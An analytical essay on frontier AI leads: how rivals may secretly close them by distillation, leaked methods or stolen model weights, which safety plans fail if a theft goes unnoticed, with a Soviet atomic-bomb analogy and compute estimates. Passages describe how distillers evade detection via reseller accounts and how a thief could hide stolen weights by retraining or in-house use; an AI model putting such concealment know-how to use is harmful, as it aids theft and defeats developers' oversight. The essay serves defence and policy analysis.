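# Designing AI safety strategies that still work if a rival secretly holds the leader's models

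## What is a lead in AI, and how can it be lost without anyone noticing?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time a rival would need to match the leader's best model, usually given in months. Many plans for handling dangerous AI depend on such a lead. If the most careful developer reaches a risky capability some months before anyone else, it can use those months to test the model, pause training, or let the people who defend computer networks use the model before attackers have anything like it. In a 2026 essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies can slow down by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, but that those projects pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that.

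Plans like this require a real lead, and a developer may only appear to have one. This can happen because a trained model can be stored in a file. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips and sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and enough compute (chips and data-centre capacity) can run the model without repeating the training.

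Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train models at or near the best capability in existence. Some publish the file containing a model's weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so customers can send in questions and get back answers but never receive the weights. The strongest American models are closed in this sense, while most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models.

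A developer can lose its lead without noticing if a rival secretly obtains its model or methods. It then keeps planning as if it were ahead, whereas a developer that knew of the loss could at least change its plans.

### How long the lead is

Nobody can directly observe how long a rival would need to catch up, so researchers use a proxy called the lag. They take the score of the rival's best released model and find when the leaders' models first scored as well. The lag is the time between that date and the release of the rival's model.

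Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures leads with an index that combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. A lag estimated from a single model is quite uncertain, though. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points.

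Estimates for Chinese models as a group are longer. 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, gives about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch average of about seven. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the difference between four months and seven probably comes from which models and dates are averaged.

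The size of a lead also depends on the type of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released a little less than seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. By October it looked no narrower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

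All these numbers may be too small. They go by release dates, and American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. The ChinaTalk analysis adds two months for this, which is the writer's own estimate. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to about nine months, as Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies made their models harder to copy. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at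 a record low of about 3 percent. This is consistent with the other estimates because it measures a difference in scores rather than time, and near the top of a test a few points can represent months of work.

These figures all depend on models that rivals have chosen to release. If a rival copied an American model and kept it for its own use, the theft would not appear in the data, and the published lag would still be six or seven months.

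### Four ways a lead shrinks

A rival can close the gap by doing its own research, training on the leader's outputs, learning the leader's unpublished methods, or taking the weights. The leader's chance of noticing is very different in each case.

A shrinking lead is easiest to see when a rival catches up independently, at least if the rival sells or publishes its models. The leader can then test each new release and shorten its estimate of the lead. It could not do this with a state project that published nothing. The leader also can't tell from a good score where the ability came from.

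Training on the leader's outputs is known as distillation. The rival sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them. This gives the rival much of the stronger model's capability without its weights. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the compute gap alone would put China about 13 months behind the United States, and that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk calls this the best estimate available but notes that there is little evidence for calibrating it.

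The leader can notice distillation because the questions have to pass through its own servers. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Just Security recounts. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the memo. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave the fullest official account in a joint advisory on 8 September, which WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises.

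The agencies name six companies in the advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. These are accusations, and several of the leading Chinese companies dispute that distillation explains their progress.

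The agencies also list signs of a campaign: accounts that run without idle periods, new subscriptions that hit their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave in step. The companies hide behind resellers known as "transfer stations", which route requests through other countries and spread them over many paid accounts. A provider that detects a campaign can give suspected accounts shallower reasoning or quietly switch them to a weaker model. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by 90 to 99 percent.

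Even so, the leader sees only part of the loss. It can count exchanges but cannot see how much a rival's model learned from them. Some transfer stations also sell their ordinary customers' conversations as training data. The agencies date the activity to late 2024 but did not publish their advisory until almost two years later.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute, leave far fewer traces when they leak. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres, called them much harder to secure than weights because a secret can be a couple of lines of code. An employee can memorise one and take it to a new job. She gave the example of a Google engineer who took over 500 documents on chip design, a case that became known because there were documents to find. Some ideas leak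 without any crime, through blog posts and conversation, so the leader has no theft to detect.

### Why stolen weights can stay hidden

Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the developer's service keeps running and its customers notice nothing. The only evidence is whatever trace the copying left in the developer's logs, which a skilled intruder will try to remove. The stolen copy is also easy to move. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data, and the engineers planned to train a model on chips they had rented there and fly home with it. The story doesn't involve theft, but it shows that a trained model can be carried in luggage.

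The thief has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. A developer that learned of it would tighten its security, which might stop the thief from getting its next, more valuable model. The developer might also speed up its work or ask its government to retaliate. If it suspects nothing, it may keep holding back for safety reasons while the thief works with the same model.

The thief can also use the model without being exposed. It can keep the copy in-house to write code, help with research or generate training data for other models, so that no outsider ever gets to test it. If it wants a public product, it can train the copy further until its style and habits change, then release it under its own name. Outsiders might still find the result suspiciously close to the American original, but distillation also produces models that resemble the original, and it is now the standard explanation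 when a Chinese model does. A developer that sees its own model's habits in a rival's product, or a sudden jump in the rival's scores, will probably conclude that the rival trained on its model's answers rather than stole the model itself.

The chance that a theft succeeds depends on the developer's defences, which security specialists rate on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Security level 1 (SL1) holds off amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and SL3 organised cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some still well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since companies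 do not publish their level, and it is now well over a year old. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows companies' safety commitments, found that published policies planned for only SL3 to SL4 even for very powerful models. Anthropic's standard at the time covered most attackers, but not state programmes that target the company specifically or many of its own insiders. Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 only for the stage when humans have almost no part in AI research. AI Lab Watch also thought that a developer would need at least about two years to reach SL5, so it would have to start long before it needed the protection.

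### The public record

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Attempts to steal AI technology have since increased, at least by the count of the security company CrowdStrike. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that CrowdStrike had tied Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, with AI a particular goal. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and an attack on a technology company does not show that a model was copied. The American government's public accusations in 2026, made in the April memo and the September advisory, concern distillation.

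The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. A theft enters the record only if the developer detects it, becomes sure of it and tells the public. A company with customers and investors to reassure may prefer to say nothing. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief would want to protect its source.

Let *d* be the chance that a theft, had one happened, would be public knowledge by now. If nobody reports thefts that never took place, the absence of any report multiplies the odds that a theft has happened by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, so the absence of reports is strong evidence against a theft. If *d* is 0.1, the odds fall by only a tenth, and anyone who was worried should remain almost as worried. The value of *d* is unknown, but it is probably lowest for the state agencies that SL3 does not stop, because the skills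 that get an intruder into a data centre also help it avoid detection.

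## Which parts of a safety plan fail when a rival secretly has the same model?

In plans for handling dangerous AI, a lead gives a developer time to pause, time for safety research, a head start to pass on to defenders, bargaining power, and the standing to set norms by example. Secret theft of the developer's model damages some of these advantages much more than others.

### The five jobs of a lead

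Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead, and a rival copied its best model yesterday without anyone noticing.

The developer cannot show that the model is safe, so it stops work on the successor for four months. It expects to still be two months ahead when it resumes. But the rival has stolen the model and starts level. If it builds on the model as fast as the developer would have, it will be four months ahead by the end of the pause, and at half that speed it will be two months ahead. Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down by the length of their lead gives the wrong answer here, because the developer's true lead is zero. The pause spares the developer an accident of its own but does not stop the rival from training the riskier successor.

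Safety research holds up a little better. The developer might use its six-month head start to find out whether the model deceives its testers, hoping to have the answer before anyone builds the next generation. The theft removes the head start, but the findings still apply exactly to the stolen copy because it is the same model. If the developer keeps them secret to protect its lead instead of publishing them, however, the rival will go ahead without them.

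A head start for defenders means giving the model to chosen security teams before general release, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software. A rival that has stolen the model can search for the same weaknesses from the day of the theft. The defenders don't know this, so they may schedule their fixes around the release date instead of hurrying. The head start still has some value, because each fix also stops the thief from using that weakness.

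The leader also loses bargaining power without knowing it. It offers to slow down or share benefits if the rival accepts inspections, and it counts on the rival's fear of falling further behind. A rival that secretly holds the model has no such fear, so the leader may ask for too much and lose an agreement it could have had, or put off talks to extend a lead that no longer exists.

Setting norms by example is the part of a safety plan that a secret theft harms least. A leading company that tests its models thoroughly and delays risky releases makes it harder for others to call such care impractical. Other developers still believe the leader is ahead, so its example still influences everyone except the thief. If the theft later becomes public, that influence could weaken, because competitors could point to a careful company that held back and lost its advantage anyway.

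### Known and hidden theft

A developer that discovers a theft can call off the pause or propose a joint one, tell defenders to make their repairs at once, and negotiate knowing what its rival has. In the six-month example, it would be level with its rival. If it didn't know about the theft, it would go through with the pause and fall up to four months behind.

The harm from pausing while a rival secretly has the same model depends on what the plan is meant to prevent. If the main danger is a hostile state gaining power over others, the pause helps that state. If the main danger is people losing control of a very capable model, the pause still halts one of the two projects that could cause this. If the leader kept racing instead, it would keep up with the rival, but both would be building systems that neither had shown to be safe.

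### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a lead of this kind from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs, and American intelligence did not know how far.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts how analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates tried to predict the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. Five days later, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

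Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr's (2009) introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test. Theft therefore explains only part of the error, since taking two years off the most probable date still gives mid-1951, later than the actual test.

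Much of the remaining error came from uranium. The analysts believed that the Soviets lacked good ore and that this cancelled out whatever Moscow had gained from spying and from captured German scientists. But in early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. They also used America's own progress as the timetable, which didn't allow for a rival that had learned from it. Published figures for the lag between AI models similarly leave out stolen copies.

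Several American policies assumed that the country's monopoly on atomic bombs would last for years. In the War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947), officials estimated that only the United States would have bombs in significant quantities for perhaps eight to fifteen years, and they expected no foreign attack during that time. They wrote that the most disadvantageous possibilities must set the minimum measures for security. But even their most pessimistic timetable, in which a country broke a future agreement on atomic energy, left about five years before the threat began. The agreement they had in mind would also have let the United States keep its bombs for those five years while no other country had any.

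The build-up of the Air Force followed a similar calendar. In January 1948 Time reported that a presidential commission under the lawyer Thomas Finletter wanted an air force able to deal with an atomic attack by 1 January 1953, which the commissioners called "A-day". The US Air Force's *The United States Air Force and Atomic Warfare* (1948), a letter to the head of the bomber force, argued that only the decisive use of atomic weapons could defeat the Soviet Union. According to a paper the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered in 1949, the current war plan opened with mainly atomic attacks on 70 target areas. Such a plan does not strictly need a monopoly, but it is far more dangerous to carry out against a country that can reply in kind. Allies had also assumed an American monopoly. One French reaction in *Grave Doubts Held*, a newspaper report from September 1949, was that the Atlantic Treaty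 would have been good if America had kept its monopoly.

The military planners were somewhat lucky that A-day turned out to be roughly right. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Soviet engineers had a stolen design but still had to mine the uranium and make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished model.

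One American programme made no assumption about when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Weather planes carried paper filters to catch radioactive dust, and by spring 1949 they were flying routinely, although official estimates still put a Soviet test at least a year away. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska came back with radioactive filters, which set off the system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111. After further flights, the contractor Tracerlab, the Los Alamos laboratory and British scientists examined samples. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

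The filters worked because a bomb exploded in the open air throws out debris, however its makers learned to build it. They could not detect the spying that had brought the test forward, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies, was arrested only some months later. The belief that there was plenty of time also put the detection programme at risk. In a 1966 history for the CIA's journal, Northrup and Rock describe repeated fights over the programme's budget. In September 1949, while scientists were analysing the first samples, officials approved another cut to its research, which they then had to reverse.

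Some US officials were slow to accept the evidence. According to Foreign Policy, the CIA's director reported abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific to Truman on 9 September. Eleven days later, another paper by his analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who had made deep cuts in military spending, preferred for a while to believe that the Soviets had only had a laboratory accident.

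Once Truman accepted the evidence, the plans could change. In October General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the country had to review its rate of military spending, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*. The main reassessment was the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, dated 14 April 1950. It called for much larger forces and better air and civil defence so that the United States and its allies could survive a surprise atomic attack. It came seven and a half months after the test, which is slightly longer than the lead that current estimates give American AI companies over Chinese ones.

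### Four tests for a safety measure

The following four tests are original here and are not an established standard. They apply to any measure that a developer or government proposes.

1. The effect test: does the measure still lower risk if the rival has the model today?
2. The trigger test: does the rule for using the measure rest on facts that the developer can observe?
3. The false-belief test: does a mistaken belief in a lead make things worse than having no plan?
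4. The response test: does the plan set out what changes if the developer finds or suspects a theft?

A measure passes the effect test if it still has some benefit when a rival has the same model. Repairing software passes because the thief can't exploit a fixed vulnerability either. A pause by one developer passes if it is meant to prevent that developer's own accidents, but fails if it is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of the world until someone has made it safe.

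The trigger test depends on what a developer can see. It can see its own model's test results and security logs, but not what a rival keeps on private servers. "Stop when our model can plan a cyberattack unaided" is therefore a usable trigger, though the developer still has to measure that ability well. "Stop as long as we are three months ahead" isn't, because a theft could end the lead without changing the developer's estimate of it. A-day, a date derived from guesses about the Soviet programme, fails the same test, but radioactive dust on a filter passes because the Air Force could check for it.

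The false-belief test distinguishes ineffective measures from harmful ones. If the leader sets a good example and the thief ignores it, the leader has lost little. If defenders repair software too slowly because they think they have months, they are still safer than if they had never started. But if the aim is to stay ahead of a hostile state, a long pause based on a lead the developer doesn't have can leave it worse off than having no plan. This is the most serious of the four failures because following the plan causes the harm.

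The response test covers suspicion as well as proof, since a developer's only evidence may be an odd log entry or a rival's unexplained jump in ability. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one proposal that addresses the test, an American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A special division would track rivals' progress and prepare detailed response plans for several emergencies, including the theft of model weights. A good plan would also need to say how much evidence is enough to act and who decides. Johnson's reaction in 1949 is a reason to settle this early, because an official whose budget depends on a lead is badly placed to judge whether the lead is gone.

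### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long designed for a similar problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that users must be able to change the key, the secret information that sets how a message is scrambled. An enemy that captures a machine built this way still cannot read the messages without the key. If the key leaks, the users replace it, and only the messages sent under the old one are exposed.

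Designers of a safety plan can ask what a rival must not know for the plan to work. The American air-sampling programme depended little on secrecy. Burr writes that the Soviets learned from spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected their test. Even with that knowledge, they could not explode a bomb in the open air without leaving debris.

Unlike a captured cipher machine, which gives the enemy no new power, a stolen model can write code and do research for whoever runs it. A cipher's owner can also change the key after a theft, but model weights have no key to change. The stolen model goes on working even if the developer trains a better one.

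A cryptographer loses little by assuming that the enemy knows the method, because public methods can be as secure as secret ones, and are often more secure after outsiders have tried to break them. A developer that always assumed its model had been stolen would lose more. It would never use a lead that did exist, and might rush through months in which it could have tested safely. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good rule for the defences around a model, but it isn't enough to decide whether to pause.

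### Plans with alternatives

A developer that doesn't know whether its lead is real can avoid relying entirely on having one. In many safety plans, the developer must detect a danger in time, then pause, then solve the problem before others catch up, and the plan fails if any step fails. A plan with eight independent conditions, each 90 percent likely to hold, has a 43 percent chance of success (0.9^8). If any one of several measures would be enough, three independent measures that each succeed half the time give an 87.5 percent chance of success.

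In practice, the measures are rarely independent, and they often all depend on the lead being real. For example, suppose three measures each have a 60 percent chance of working if the lead is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. One of them could be replaced with a measure that needs no lead and has a 40 percent chance either way. These figures are invented, and they assume that the measures are independent of one another once we know whether the lead is real.

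| Plan | Chance that at least one measure works, if the lead is real | The same chance, if the rival has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures that need a lead | 94% | 27% |
| Two that need a lead, one that does not | 90% | 51% |

The replacement is a weaker measure when the lead is real, and including it loses the plan about three percentage points. If the rival has the model, including it gains the plan about 24 points. So a developer should count how many of its measures would still work without the lead, not just how many it has.

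Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 has two lines of defence. The company tries to train its models not to pursue harmful goals, and it puts limits around them in case the training fails. While a model runs on Google's servers, one defence can still work if the other fails. A thief would get the model without the limits and could try to undo the training, so a theft could remove both defences.

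Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a more varied plan. Her project would aim to build AGI before America's adversaries, but its leaders could give up the race if they found they could not win it safely. Meanwhile, a separate team would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, and this work would still be of use if the project lost its lead.

Alternatives have their own drawbacks. A company with a limited number of safety researchers may end up with three half-finished measures when it could have had one that worked, and someone still has to work through at least one of them in detail. One measure can also weaken another. Giving defenders early access puts the model within reach of more people, which gives a thief more chances to steal it and weakens every other measure that needs a lead.

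## How much of a lead is left after the weights are stolen?

In the six-month example, the rival built on the stolen model either as fast as the developer would have or at half that speed. A rival's actual speed depends on which parts of the developer's lead it did not steal. A frontier developer's lead has five parts: the weights of its best model, its algorithmic secrets, the software and know-how around the model, its compute, and its staff.

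### What a single theft transfers

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, and with it the benefit of the compute that the developer spent on training.

The thief gets much less of the developer's algorithmic secrets. The weights show how large the model is and how its layers fit together, but not what data the developer used, how it ordered the training, or which experiments failed. The thief can therefore run the model and train it further, but can't easily build a successor by the developer's methods. An intruder who has reached the weights may also be able to take training code and documents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists weights, code and data as separate things to protect, and a developer whose weights are stolen shouldn't assume that it lost nothing else.

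The software around a model lets it serve many users at once, run experiments, edit code and have its work checked. Free tools can replace some of this, but the thief has to fit them to its own systems. Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a related problem to investors, according to excerpts published by the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻, *DeepSeek融资会议实录*, 2026). He said a new employee gets to know a company in about two months, whereas today's models cannot learn on the job, so someone has to explain every colleague and project to them. The leader's staff have already built ways to give their model this background, but the stolen copy comes with no information about the thief's code.

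Liang's remarks come from a leaked transcript. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026 and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. Fortune (2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either. But it also reports that Liang suspended a later funding deal, partly out of frustration at online reports of what he had told investors. So he probably said something similar, though the wording and figures may be inaccurate.

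Stealing the weights does not give a rival the leader's researchers, but the leader's advantage in talent may be small to begin with. Liang said that American and Chinese researchers differ little in ability, and that the remaining gap in talent comes from the gap in compute, because people with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. He had a reason to tell investors that he lacked money and chips rather than a good team. Still, 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more of them now stay there to work.

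### The compute gap

Stealing a model's weights does not transfer any compute, and compute is where the United States is furthest ahead. 80,000 Hours puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports a similar gap, based on chip sales and company accounts. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1, without counting any other American owners.

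Epoch counts chips by who owns them. Its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, though Epoch thinks these are too few to close much of the gap. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent, for instance, has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and Epoch counts chips like these as American. 80,000 Hours describes renting as China's biggest source of American compute, so the gap in what each country's companies can use is probably smaller than the gap in what they own.

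The ratios for newly made chips are higher. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China. The Institute for Progress estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026, assuming no chips reach China through exports or smuggling. Many do, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

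A national ratio is also a poor guide to the thief's compute, because the thief would be one company or one state project. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is nearly 90 times DeepSeek's total, although the comparison is rough because the H generation includes several chips. OpenAI had about five times as much as DeepSeek even at the end of 2023.

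The Chinese government would be much better placed than any one Chinese company if it pooled their chips. Epoch estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, so China's 5 percent is roughly 1 million. Anthropic used about 1.19 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI used more, but only about half of its compute that year went to research and training. A Chinese state project that took over every chip in the country could therefore put about as much compute into research and training as OpenAI did. Liang complained that China spreads its resources over too many companies, and an American developer's advantage over any one of them depends partly on China continuing to do so.

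For now, Chinese companies can't simply buy the chips they lack. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, published after the leak in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek's Liang needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers, and Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* notes that the 200,000 chips cover only the training of one model, not research. The shortage may ease somewhat soon. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expects Huawei to start delivering chips designed for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

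### What a thief can do with fewer chips

If the thief has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and divides it between tasks in the same way, it runs 1,000 copies of the model as programmers and researchers while the leader runs 16,000. It also runs one experiment for every 16 of the leader's, so it learns more slowly which ideas work.

Training a successor from scratch is harder still. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips are 8 percent of the 200,000 that Liang wanted. A training run that took three months on 200,000 chips would take more than three years on 16,000, assuming the same efficiency per chip. A thief in this position would probably train a smaller model or keep improving the stolen one, which usually takes less compute than starting again.

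The stolen model could ease the shortage a little. Liang argued that AI can now write the code that used to tie developers to Nvidia's software, so a strong programming model could help a thief get more out of Huawei's chips. He also said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers spend their time preparing training data, because the company cannot afford to buy data of American quality. A stolen model could produce much of this data without querying the leader's servers.

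The compute gap gives much less protection against a thief who wants to attack someone. Looking for a weakness in one piece of software may take only a few copies of the model, which even a company short of chips can run. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute may fall behind in research but still be able to break into a hospital's network.

### How a stolen copy ages

The leader keeps improving its models after the theft, so a stolen copy falls behind if the thief leaves it unchanged. One way to measure the gap is by the length of task each model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A frontier model copied *a* months ago can then complete tasks 2^(−*a*/4) times as long as the current frontier model can. At six months, this is about 0.35, so if the newest model can do a 16-hour task, the copy can do one of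 a little under six hours.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. The six-month-old copy is at 55% of the frontier if the length doubles every seven months, and at 25% if it doubles every three months.

If the thief also improves the copy, at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace, the ratio after *t* months is 2^(−(1 − *r*)*t*/4). The table assumes that the doubling time is four months and that the thief stole the leader's best model at the time.

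| What the thief does | Task length relative to the frontier after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the copy unchanged | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Improves it at a quarter of the leader's pace | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Improves it at half the leader's pace | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Improves it at the leader's pace | 1 | 1 |
| Steals the newest model every 6 months | 0.35, then 1 after the new theft | 0.35, then 1 after the new theft |

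Nobody knows *r*, the thief's research speed as a fraction of the leader's, for a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute. For illustration, if research speed is proportional to compute, *r* is one sixteenth, and the stolen model falls behind almost as fast as if the thief never improved it. If speed grows with the square root of compute, *r* is a quarter, and if it grows with the fourth root, *r* is a half.

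A thief that can break in repeatedly does better than one with a modest research programme. If it steals the weights every six months, its copy is three months old on average and never falls below 0.35 of the frontier, and it doesn't need to train anything. But each break-in gives the developer another chance to notice.

A thief can raise *r* by having the stolen copy work on its own improvement, but the leader can run many more copies of its model on the same work. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. It argues that a short-term compute advantage could become permanent if AI systems start to speed up their own development. If the leader's task length came to double every two months, an unchanged six-month-old copy would be at only 0.125 of the frontier in the table's terms.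 But a new theft would then be worth more too, because it would give the thief all of the leader's accelerated progress at once.

All of these ratios assume that the leader keeps improving its models. If the leader pauses, the stolen copy stops falling further behind, and if that copy matches the leader's best model, any improvement the thief makes puts the thief ahead. The copy also keeps its abilities, so a year later it can still break into any system it could break into when it was stolen, unless someone has fixed the weakness it uses.

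### Are the weights the most valuable part?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives reasons to think that stolen weights could erode a lead and that some of it would remain. The company recommends SL3 for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It accepts that a thief could use such a model to develop more powerful ones, with effects on society that may be long-lasting. But it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who took only the weights would therefore get only part of the benefit, which in the company's view counts against security measures that would greatly slow its own innovation.

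This fits Liang's point about the new employee, but it is a prediction, and the company making it would bear the burden of stricter security. The threshold also depends on what a model has done inside Google, which doesn't show how much the same model would speed up a rival with different tools. A developer could test this by giving its model to a separate team with none of its internal software and a small share of its chips, then measuring how much of the speed-up remains.

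Google DeepMind still reserves SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. It says that someone with such a model and "adequate computational resources" could soon reach far more powerful capabilities, possibly with catastrophic results. Google DeepMind (2025) had already cited the spread of these abilities as a reason for especially strong security. The argument is that such a model can write the missing software and rediscover many of the missing methods. Liang expects something similar once models can learn continuously, because they could then develop their own successors.

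The two positions apply to different stages of automation. While people still do much of the research, a thief needs the developer's software, methods and staff to get the full benefit of the weights. As the model becomes able to do more of the research by itself, a thief gains more of the lead by stealing the weights. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were also concerned about more than weights. They ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance, hardware protection for weights, code and data together fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights alone eighth. These rankings are expert opinion and don't settle how much a thief could do with the weights alone.

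### The part that outsiders can measure

Even a model that can do all of the research needs chips to run on. Compute is also the only one of the five parts of the lead that outsiders can measure reasonably well and that a theft doesn't reduce. Outsiders cannot see a rival's weights, unpublished methods or internal software. They can count its researchers to some extent, but a good enough stolen model could do much of the researchers' work.

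The compute figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and it does not know what type of owner holds a significant minority of the world's chips. But the gap is large enough that big errors would not erase it. If China had twice the compute that 80,000 Hours assumes, the ratio would still be 8 to 1. Inspectors could count the chips more exactly under an agreement between the two countries.

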